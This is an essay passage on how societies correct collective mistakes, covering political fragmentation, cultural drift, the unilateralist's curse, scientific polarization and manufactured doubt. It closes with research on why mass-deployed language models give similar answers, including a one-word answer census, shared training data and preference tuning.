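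Mokyr argues that Europe's political division protected unpopular ideas, because a thinker whom one ruler wanted to silence could move, or send his manuscript, to another ruler's territory. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and forbade him to publish, a Dutch printer brought out his last great book in Leiden. Division alone would not have been enough, because an idea that is safe in one small country may never leave it. Mokyr therefore gives equal weight to the Republic of Letters, the network of scholars who wrote to each other across borders, mostly in Latin at first. Europe thus had many separate authorities but a shared audience, which is close to the arrangement that did best in Derex and Boyd's virus experiment, where pairs worked separately and then swapped members.

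Scheidel argues that Europe had so many states because no empire reunited Rome's territory, while Chinese dynasties kept reuniting China. Europe's rulers had to compete with one another and bargain with their own nobles, cities and churches, so none of them could stop a promising development everywhere. Exploration is the standard example. The Ming court's decision to end its great voyages after 1433 was final, whereas Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal and went to Spain.

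(It is an odd illustration. The experts who turned Columbus down thought that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and they were right. He survived because there was a continent in the way, which turned out very badly for the people living on it. Having many rulers to ask protects bad ideas as well as good ones.)

Other historians object that India was divided for much of its history without having an industrial revolution, and that Europe itself was divided for about a thousand years before it had one. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain pulled ahead because of coal and colonies. If he is right, being a single empire did not hold China back much before then. Division also meant almost constant war.

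Competition did not always favour better ideas. In "Witch Trials" (2018), Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ studied more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft in Europe and found that trials were most common where Catholic and Protestant churches competed hardest for followers. They suggest that each church used the trials to advertise how well it could protect people from the devil.

Scheidel answers the first objection by claiming only that Europe's division was necessary, not that it was sufficient. That is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because there has been only one original industrial revolution. I find the modest version believable, that censors had a harder time in Europe because authors could leave.

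### Whose mistakes get into the history books?

Kelsey, Wan Li and the Quakers are famous because they turned out to be right. A list of people like them will always make dissent look good, because it leaves out the dissenters who were wrong.

To find out whether acting differently helps, we would also have to count the many cases where people did so and the mistake survived, such as Semmelweis's excellent year of results and household farming in Anhui in 1961. We would have to include the dissenters who were wrong, such as doctors who held out against good vaccines, and the harm done by tolerating them.

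Societies have also corrected some mistakes that everybody was making. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the CFC gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Industrial countries all used CFCs, and because they share one atmosphere, no country could have served as an unaffected comparison by giving them up. Governments still agreed in 1987 to cut production, relying on chemistry and measurements of the ozone. The correction required two chemists to think differently, but it did not depend on anyone first living without CFCs.

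Historical cases can show how acting differently helps to correct a mistake, but not how often it does, because the evidence is biased in two ways. It leaves out failed dissent, which makes variety look better than it is. It also leaves out the mistakes that everybody made and nobody ever corrected, which makes variety look less necessary than it is. These mistakes matter most for the argument, but historians can't count them because they presumably make them too.

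### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks that a class of uncorrected mistakes is now piling up. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that humans became so successful through natural selection working on behaviour that people copy from each other. He says a culture stays adaptive only if it has enough variety and selection for the rate at which its surroundings and its own habits are changing, just as a driver stays on the road only if she can see and steer fast enough for her speed and the bends ahead.

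He thinks this worked well three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were largely independent and reluctant to change. The population doubled only about once in a thousand years, so conditions changed slowly. A culture that picked up a harmful habit was soon destroyed by war, famine or disease, and its neighbours took over.

Since then, several things have moved in the wrong direction at once. Peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, which are now merging into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace, wealth and medicine, cultures rarely die out. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so old habits go out of date faster. We also treat activists as heroes for changing the culture, though their reasons mostly have nothing to do with whether the changes are adaptive.

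Hanson makes an exception for anything that one person or firm can easily change alone. Technology and business methods still vary a great deal, and bad ones still fail. He worries about norms that everyone around you enforces, such as when to marry or how long to stay in school. He compares these to the features that define a species, which evolve faster when there are many small species than when there is a single big one.

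His main example of a harmful change is falling birth rates, and he also suggests mental illness, drug addiction, and too much spending on education and medicine. Some of the change is a random walk, and some is a return to the habits of our foraging ancestors, which he thinks explains why we have more leisure, travel and democracy and less religion and war. He expects that if the trends continue, the world's population and economy will shrink and innovation will stop. Insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, will then come to dominate the world, grow rich, and make the same mistake again. There are about 400,000 Amish today, so if they keep doubling every twenty years, they will number about 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three.

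He doesn't claim to have a good remedy. Splitting the world into small, isolated cultures would help, but it would be hard to enforce and bad for innovation, and bringing back war, poverty and disease would obviously be harmful.

#### Is it true?

Hanson is surely right that many small cultures have disappeared, but it is less certain whether the surviving ones are still converging. In "Worldwide divergence of values" (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries and found that national values had moved further apart since 1981, especially on tolerance and personal freedom. Hanson could reply that his claim is about elites, while the surveys cover everyone, but he would then need evidence about elites, which his essay doesn't provide.

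He may also overestimate how quickly past societies corrected their mistakes. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast selection between groups could work. Between 2% and 31% of groups died out in each generation, but even at those rates a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Peasant cultures that drifted into harmful customs may therefore have kept them for a very long time.

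His best evidence is that birth rates have fallen in countries as different as Italy, Iran and South Korea. A worldwide monoculture could explain this, but so could the simpler explanation that contraception, schooling for girls and lower child mortality reached all these countries. These changes would have had much the same effect even if the cultures had remained separate.

Hanson's forecast about innovation is even weaker. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which agrees with him that modern culture is badly maladapted, calls it the weakest part of his argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people have fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who built the model Hanson cites, wrote that its results were not a forecast. Boyd thinks universities and laboratories have made progress depend much less on the number of people. Hanson says Boyd probably doesn't know the economics. Hanson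 concedes that cheap enough human-level AI could keep innovation going, though he doubts it will arrive in time.

#### Is an adaptive culture a good one?

Hanson calls a culture adaptive if its members survive and pass it on. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks who should mind if ours isn't adaptive. If the Amish replace us because they have more children, selection between cultures is working as he says it should. The losses he describes, such as liberal values and several centuries of innovation, matter only to people who already care about those things. The paper asks why he doesn't just say that our culture is in danger and that we like it.

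Hanson replied that this is more or less what he means. He says we value things about our culture that will be lost if very different people replace it, and he talks about the view from outside to make us notice the threat. In the essay he adds that your descendants have to exist before they can achieve anything you want them to.

That is a good reason to care whether a culture can survive, but it doesn't make survival a test of whether a practice is right. Slavery lasted for thousands of years under the kind of selection whose loss Hanson regrets, and slaveholding empires did much of the conquering. The abolitionists match his description of activists who push for big changes with little regard for adaptive pressure. If correcting a mistake means moving towards whatever survives, it is hard to say what mistake the abolitionists corrected.

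## When does variety make correction harder?

Variety can make it harder for a society to correct its mistakes. Governments ended the damage to the ozone layer by getting almost every country to do the same thing. In other cases, one person acting alone can sometimes do harm that nobody can undo, or people who disagree sometimes stop believing each other's evidence.

### When everyone has to change together

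A country that gave up CFCs alone would have paid the whole cost and shared the benefit with everybody else. Factories elsewhere could also have taken over its production. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, dealt with this by making it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and later a fund to help pay for substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

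The Montreal Protocol required countries to act alike without requiring them to hold the same views, and it worked partly because some countries had acted early and scientists monitored the gases independently. The United States and Sweden had banned most CFC spray cans by 1980, which showed that people could manage without them. The treaty commits its members to regular reviews, and in 1990 they turned the original 50% cut into a complete phase-out. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was making one of the banned gases again, and measurements from South Korea and Japan helped to trace much of it to eastern China.

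A drawback of acting together is that nobody is left to show what the alternative would have been like. This matters little for CFCs, because chemists can test the reactions in a laboratory. It would matter much more if every country adopted the same school curriculum.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia so he could shoot them. Many other people could have done this but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

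Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin to illustrate a general problem. Suppose *n* people could each do something that would harm everybody. All of them mean well and they judge independently, but each has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it is a good idea. Then

chance that at least one of them does it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

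If each person has a 2% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one person makes it is 10% with five people, 64% with fifty and 98% with two hundred. Fifty people deciding by majority vote would almost never make it. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here because the most optimistic member, rather than the majority, decides for everyone.

Independence, which makes a crowd's average more accurate, is harmful here. If all fifty people copied one of them, the chance of disaster would fall from 64% to 2%.

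The reverse problem arises when everybody has to agree before anything can happen. If a treaty needs fifty governments to ratify it and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing, it will fail 64% of the time. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by coming into force once eleven countries had ratified it, provided they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

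Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share what they know before anyone acts, or hold a vote and accept the result. They also suggest that someone who cannot consult the others imagine that all of them have decided against the plan, since her own decision matters only in that case, and ask whether she still believes in it. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the plan looks at all beneficial. If four people could each act, each should do so only if the plan looks better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the errors in their estimates.

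The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" means accepting a group's decision without accepting its opinion. American microbiologists did roughly this in 1974, when they stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety rules. They kept arguing about the danger, and agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

#### What about the mavericks?

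Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their argument, because much progress came from people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were probably too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right balance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the same historical record as its main objection to their argument.

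The formula supports the mavericks just as well. If a plan is good but each of fifty people has only a 2% chance of seeing that, there is a 64% chance that somebody tries it, compared with 2% for one person. Whether variety helps depends on how much harm a bad trial does compared with the good of a successful one. Semmelweis could have abandoned handwashing the next day if it had made things worse, but nobody could recapture the rabbits.

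This suggests letting people experiment freely when the harm stays local and they can stop, and requiring wider agreement when it spreads or lasts. Mill's condition that people experiment at their own risk partly achieves this. But a person who misjudges a plan may also misjudge whether it is reversible. Austin, for example, reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

### What if an invention could destroy civilisation?

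Bostrom, a philosopher, extended the argument to technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. We have not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His example is an atomic bomb that anybody could make from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the penalty, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that real bombs would need materials that are very hard to produce.

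Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

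He describes variety of motives as part of the problem, but he doesn't expect much from making people more alike. If a single destructive person is enough to do the damage, having fewer such people helps little unless there are none. He guesses that halving their number might reduce the risk from this kind of invention by only 5 or 10%.

He thinks a general solution would need much better policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's income.

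In a sceptical blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. The lack of data is a fair answer to people who say the danger is already growing, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a single sufficiently bad invention could arrive without any trend leading up to it.

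Bostrom raises a more important objection himself, which is that constant surveillance could make people bland and conventional, and that a bad ideology might capture a world government. That government might then never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way, which would lock in the ideology worldwide. His argument supports a power to stop acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose and gives no reason to suppress unusual opinions, but a government with constant surveillance could do both. Choosing between the danger of such acts and the danger of such a government requires knowing roughly how likely each is, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

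### When people stop believing each other's evidence

Doctors have disagreed for decades about whether Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks, can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether much longer treatment helps. Most say no to both, citing randomised trials. A minority who treat patients with lasting symptoms say yes, citing their own patients and animal studies. Many in the majority regard the minority as quacks, and many in the minority think industry money has biased the majority's research. Allen Steere, who first identified the disease, received death threats after he argued that doctors were diagnosing it too often.

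In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) show how a split like this could arise among people who are all honest and want the same thing. They took Zollman's model, in which doctors choose between an old drug and a new one, and let every doctor see everyone's results. Then they made each doctor trust a colleague's results less the more their beliefs differed.

A doctor who hears a report considers what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it were not, and takes a weighted average:

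new belief = *t* × (belief if the result is real) + (1 − *t*) × (belief if it is not)

The weight *t* is her confidence that the result is real. In one version of the model,

*t* = 1 − min(1, *m* × *d*) × (1 − *q*)

Here *d* is the gap between the two doctors' beliefs, *m* is how quickly distrust grows with that gap, and *q* is how likely she thought such a result was before she heard about it. If they believe the same thing, *t* is 1 and she accepts the report completely. Once *m* × *d* reaches 1, *t* equals *q*, so the report has no effect on her.

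Suppose the old drug works for 50% of patients and the new one for either 60% or 40%. Ian is 70% confident that the new drug is better, and Jill is 25% confident. Distrust grows at a rate of *m* = 2, so they ignore each other once their beliefs are 50 points apart. Ian gives ten patients the new drug and seven recover, which raises his confidence to 92%. If Jill trusted him completely, hers would rise to 63% and she would start using the new drug. But she thinks there is only an 18% chance that his report is true, so her confidence rises to just 29%.

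Both have moved in the right direction, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 points to 63. Jill will now ignore anything Ian reports unless the gap narrows again. She can't learn from her own patients either, because she gives them the old drug, whose success rate she already knows.

Without distrust, every simulated group eventually agreed, usually on the better drug. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of the groups split permanently, 40% agreed on the better drug and 10% agreed on the worse one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the results depend on the settings chosen. The 50% includes groups in which only one doctor held out. When distrust was milder, so that no doctor completely ignored another, the groups always agreed in the end but took two or three times as long on average.

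A divided group in this model has plenty of variety. Some of its doctors use one drug and some use the other, the same arrangement that exposed the problem in Vienna. But the doctors who most need to learn from the comparison don't believe its results. Transient diversity helps a group because the disagreement ends once the evidence is in, but in this group it persists. More communication would not help, since every doctor already sees all the results.

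### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that political opponents wrote good Wikipedia articles together, which suggests that disagreement does not usually lead to this kind of distrust. They studied about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles on American conservatism and American liberalism, and used a program to grade the quality of the articles.

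Articles whose editors had more varied politics got higher grades, even after allowing for length, the number of edits and the number of editors. The link was strongest for political articles, where a one-unit increase in political variety multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19, compared with about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

The factor of 19 probably makes the effect sound larger than it is. Shi and colleagues measured variety by the variance of the editors' scores, which ran from −1 to +1. A one-unit increase in variance is the difference between a team whose editors all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the calculation used the same scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12%.

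The measures are also rough. The estimates of editors' politics could be checked against survey answers from only 28 editors, and the correlation was a modest 0.35. The program was trained on grades given by Wikipedia's own editors, so its scores measure how good an encyclopaedia article is, not whether it is true. Editors also choose what to work on, so those willing to work with opponents may already be better editors.

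The discussion pages behind the articles suggest why the mixed teams were able to keep working together. Their members argued more than members of uniform teams did, but less abusively. They also kept to a narrower range of subjects, used a more varied vocabulary, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view.

Wikipedia also has only one article on each topic. Jill can ignore Ian and carry on prescribing, but a conservative who wants to change the climate change article has to deal with the liberals already editing it. James Evans, one of the researchers, told the University of Chicago that without shared rules such a place could become toxic, with shorter conversations and worse results.

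The Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia are useful to compare because their languages are very similar. Right-wing nationalists controlled the Croatian edition for years. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) treats the political divisions among Serbian editors as an advantage. But *Collective wisdom in polarized groups*, which combines a model with experiments, found that polarisation can make groups wiser or less wise, probably depending on incidental differences in how the two sides express and respond to knowledge. So the Wikipedia result shows that political opponents can work well together under shared rules, but they may not do so elsewhere.

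### Manufactured disagreement

In 1954 American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to investigate whether smoking was harmful. O'Connor and Weatherall, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, say it was really a propaganda operation that worked partly by selectively publicising misleading results. A tobacco executive later wrote "Doubt is our product" in a memo explaining the strategy.

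Selective publicity can mislead people even when every number is accurate. Suppose each honest study of a harmful product has a one-in-five chance of missing the harm. A company that pays for twenty studies can expect about four to find nothing wrong, and it can publicise those four. A reader who counts opinions will see a lively scientific debate, although the four studies are not independent evidence because one company chose them for their conclusion.

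O'Connor and Weatherall describe a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which distrust helps. One member of a scientific community always produces biased evidence, and the others do much better when they can learn to give less weight to a source whose results look implausible, although the biased member still misleads some of them.

A community is easy to deceive if it trusts everyone, but it can split permanently if its members distrust everyone who disagrees with them. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, whatever those sources believe. This rule would have led people to distrust the tobacco companies, at least while most research was honest. It would also have led them to distrust Semmelweis, whose results in 1848 were very different from those of other doctors' clinics.

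It seems better to ask how someone produced the evidence. If researchers have to register their studies in advance and report all the results, a company can't hide the sixteen that went badly, and an honest outsider loses nothing. O'Connor and Weatherall propose that a neutral group review the evidence on Lyme disease, hoping that both sides would trust the group more than they trust each other. Both remedies need shared rules but leave people free to disagree about the answer.

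### Would good reasoning make everyone agree?

Mill expected people to agree on more questions as they learned more. If he was right, variety helps people settle a question, and they can do without it on that question afterwards.

A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 gives this view some support. Suppose two people reason perfectly and start with the same assumptions about how likely everything is. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be the same. If one says there is an 80% chance of rain and the other says 40%, each learns that the other has evidence they haven't seen, and they keep adjusting until the numbers match. As Bostrom and colleagues note, the doubtful part is the assumption that people start with the same assumptions about how likely things are.

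In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the idea that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. The authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are criticising an approach to AI safety that would give machines the values humanity would hold if it knew more and thought faster. They doubt that a single such set of values exists.

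According to Leibo and colleagues, communities differ about what counts as a good argument, whether that is an experiment, a sacred text or the word of an elder. They add that people follow many inherited rules without knowing which ones matter, and that some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. They therefore prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a quilt of different patches. On this view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together even if its members don't share the same values.

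Leibo and colleagues doubt that factual questions are special, because standards of evidence are cultural too, though they later concede that better information can settle some disagreements. Their doubt goes too far. Childbed fever killed women whatever their doctors counted as evidence, and washing hands with chlorine prevented it even when the doctors rejected the theory behind the practice.

Lasting disagreement is also weaker evidence for their view than it looks. O'Connor and Weatherall's doctors all want the same thing, reason by the same rule and face a question with a right answer, yet many of their groups never agree. A dispute may last for decades only because the two sides have stopped trusting each other. But anyone who believes in convergence can explain away any dispute by saying that conditions were not ideal, which makes the belief almost impossible to test.

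Leibo and colleagues are more persuasive about values. People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, or shares according to need, effort or rank, and they can't settle the question by comparing death rates. But if there is no right answer, neither side is making a mistake, and variety can't help to correct one. Leibo and colleagues argue for tolerating such differences because forcing people to agree is coercive and leads to conflict. That is a good reason for tolerance, but it differs from Mill's.

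Slavery is a hard case for Leibo and colleagues, because abolitionists did not look for a way to live peacefully alongside slave owners. Leibo and colleagues can still support abolition, since they accept that societies may defend some widely held principles and condemn extreme acts. But they think people made these principles, so they can't easily say that abolitionists discovered something that slave owners had got wrong. Someone who believes in convergence can say this, but then has to explain what makes a moral belief correct.

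In practice, both sides have reason to protect variety on unsettled questions, but they differ about what to do when it disappears. A believer in convergence should welcome agreement if people reached it by weighing the evidence, but not if they copied each other or all relied on the same source. A survey of their opinions would not show how they came to agree.

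## Why do mass-deployed systems offer everyone similar things?

A mass-deployed system could become the one source everybody relies on, but it doesn't have to. It can serve many people and still offer them different things, as a public library does.

Charts, search engines and online shops can narrow what people see by putting popular things first, which makes those things even more popular. Chatbots don't usually rank their answers by popularity, yet different companies' chatbots often give the same answers.

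### Eight charts for the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website to find out how much a song's success depends on other people's choices, as reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Its 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. In the second half of the experiment, these worlds also listed the songs in order of downloads.

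Every world started with the same songs and with download counts at zero. Hits became bigger when visitors could see the counts, and bigger again when the site ranked the songs by them. Hits also became harder to predict, because they differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A song called "Lockdown" came first in one world and fortieth in another, and it came twenty-sixth among visitors who saw no counts.

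A music chart makes the people who share it more alike, while groups with different charts drift apart. If the whole planet shares one chart, there is no other group to compare with, so nobody can find out that the most popular song might have come fortieth under a different chart.

High quality can eventually overcome low apparent popularity. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts inverted the song chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many of the bad songs then did become more popular, but the very best songs gradually recovered. This is encouraging for things people can judge by listening for three minutes, but a medical treatment takes much longer to judge.

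### Did online journals narrow science?

Readers leafing through a printed journal come across articles they weren't looking for, while a search or hyperlink takes them straight to what other people already cite. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) looked for the effect in a database of 34 million articles, using citations from 1945 to 2005 and records of when journals went online. As more issues came online, authors cited newer articles and fewer different ones, and more of their citations went to the same few. Evans thought this might speed up consensus and narrow the range of ideas that scientists build on.

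Others found the opposite in different data. Vincent Larivière and two colleagues reported in 2009 that citations had been spreading over a larger share of papers for decades. In 2014 engineers at Google Scholar found that articles at least ten years old had received a growing share of citations since 1990, which doesn't fit Evans's finding about newer articles.

Both findings could be right. Evans estimated the effect of putting more of the literature online, while Larivière and colleagues described the overall spread of citations, which also depends on how many papers scientists write and how many references they include in each. Online access could have concentrated citations while other changes spread them out by more. In that case, online access did not make science as a whole narrower, which was the worry.

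Citations are also a poor record of reading. Open Access News (2008) asked whether researchers might be exploring more widely online and citing only what they found useful, which cannot be determined from citation counts.

### Recommendations

A recommender system gives each person a different list, unlike a bestseller chart, which shows everyone the same one. The classic kind finds products that the same customers tend to buy and suggests those. This ought to help people with unusual tastes, but the system can recommend only products that somebody has already bought, and it has the most data about popular ones.

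In a randomised experiment published in 2019, Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar tested such a system with more than a million customers of a North American retailer. The recommendations concentrated sales on fewer products. Individual customers did not necessarily buy a narrower range, and some explored new kinds of product, but they tended to explore the same ones as each other. For example, people who used to buy only crime novels might each add a cookbook, but many of them would choose the same one.

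An experiment at Spotify had the opposite result. David Holtz and colleagues (2020) gave some users personalised podcast recommendations and showed others the podcasts most popular with people of their age and sex. The personalised group listened to more podcasts. Each person's choices became about 12% less varied, but variety across the group rose by about 6%.

The two experiments disagree at least partly because they used different comparison groups. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Holtz and colleagues compared them with a kind of chart. Personalised recommendations can make people more alike than no recommendations would, but less alike than a chart would. Neither experiment is recent, and companies have changed their systems since, so the percentages may not apply to today's video feeds.

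### How many people ask the same few models?

OpenAI's researchers estimated that by July 2025 about 700 million people, around a tenth of the world's adults, were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, and Google claimed 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. These figures are a year old, the companies have a reason to report large numbers, and many people use both products. Even so, few newspapers or textbooks have had so many readers.

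These users do not all see the same text, because a chatbot writes each answer anew, with some randomness, and users ask different questions. Much of the work is also editing what users have already written. The risk of sameness is greatest when many people ask a question that has many acceptable answers and each takes the first one offered.

### Name a tree

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts that each asked for a one-word reply, such as "Name a tree". Every model answered each prompt up to eight times. Because the answers are single words, Parikh could simply count matches.

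Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% of those for tools, and rose 92% of those for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer accounted for 58%. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the replies were "serendipity".

People's answers also cluster, so Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 of the categories with a survey of American undergraduates published in 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' responses. Models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but models named it in only 3 of 828 responses.

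The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and each person counted once, while each model answered eight times. But in the 14 categories where Parikh could give every model one vote, the models' answers were still much less varied than the students'. They were as varied as an even choice among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for the students.

Country was one of the exceptions. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived. It appeared in only two of the models' 820 answers, and the rest were spread across Japan, France, Canada and other countries. Students from fifty countries would presumably have given many different answers, because people who live in different places think of different things first. Models lack this source of variety because they don't live anywhere.

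Parikh also scored each model by how unusual its answers were, in bits. An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models give it, 2 bits if a quarter do, and so on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, at 1.00. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 was the least conventional, at 5.30, and about a third of its answers were unique. Some of these were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, so some of the variety between models is error, as it is between people.

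Avoiding the favourite does not bring much variety either. When models were asked to name a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. In an earlier version of the census, 44 models were asked for an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

The census shows that models from many companies share default answers to questions that have no right answer, so correctness can't explain the agreement. It also shows that the models' answers vary less than those of the one group of people used for comparison. But a shared preference for oaks among chatbots won't stop a society from correcting a mistake, and one-word answers don't show how a model reasons or argues.

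### Why would rival companies' models agree?

Mass-deployed language models are trained on much of the same text. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models released over the previous five years and found that at least 30 had been trained partly on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Most developers also add Wikipedia, books and computer code. Each language has only one Wikipedia, so developers who use it are training on largely the same articles.

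A model could also exaggerate whatever is most common in its training text. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that this would happen even if the text reflected the world perfectly. When he asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the nurse was normally a woman with a male partner. Sometimes the model still made the nurse a woman when the opening mentioned the nurse "and his partner".

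Shared text does not mean that models just repeat the most common word. Potato is a more common word than carrot, but only 4 of 828 vegetables in the census were potatoes. The winning answer had an average share of 63%. Parikh calculates that this share would have been 12% if models had picked among their answers in proportion to how often people use each word.

However, the preference for particular answers seems to come early in training. Parikh tested four base models, which have been trained only to predict text, on a shortlist of about six leading answers per category. Each model gave the census's overall winner the highest probability in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

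There are also fewer independent models than model names, because many products are another company's model under a new label, and developers often build new models on top of old ones. Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two. A customer who bought both to check one against the other would have gained little.

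### Models that learn from models

After the base stage, developers usually train a model on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People used to write most of the examples, but other models now write many of them because it is cheaper. The model being trained can pick up patterns in their writing.

"Serendipity" may have spread in this way. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at each stage of training, along with the data. When asked to pick a word, the base version of its 32-billion-parameter model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, the model produced it 14% of the time, more often than any other word. Parikh found the word in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of these showed a model using an imaginary tool that returns random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often.

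This is only a clue, because nobody has trained the same model without those examples to see whether the habit disappears. Learning from other models also does not always make a model conventional. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, has model-written text in its training history but was the third most unusual model in the census.

If each generation of a model learns from the output of the last for long enough, rare content could vanish altogether. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that unusual content disappears first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this collapse did not happen if developers kept the original human text and added the new text to it. Developers do keep their old data, so a complete loss is unlikely. Some rare content could still be lost, because the web pages that developers collect for training now include model-written ones.

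### What preference tuning does to the second-best answer

The rewards in preference tuning could make a model drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so developers also penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. If the tuning works perfectly, the result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the chance that the original model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and π*(y) is its chance after tuning. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 100%. β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β lets the rewards dominate.

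Take a question with three acceptable answers and a β of 0.25:

| Answer | Share before tuning | Reward r | exp(r/β) | Share × exp(r/β) | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 92% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 7% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% |

Tuning raises the chance that two people who ask this question get the same answer from 38% to 85%. With a β of 1, the change is much smaller, and A's probability ends up at 66%.

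If all three answers had the same reward, their shares would not change. The formula narrows the answers only where raters prefer one to another, but it exaggerates small preferences. Developers commonly set the rewards so that the gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, and that the original model gave both answers equally often. The odds are 1.5, and dividing their logarithm by 0.25 raises them to the fourth power, which is about 5. So a 60% preference for A makes the tuned model give A about five times out of six.

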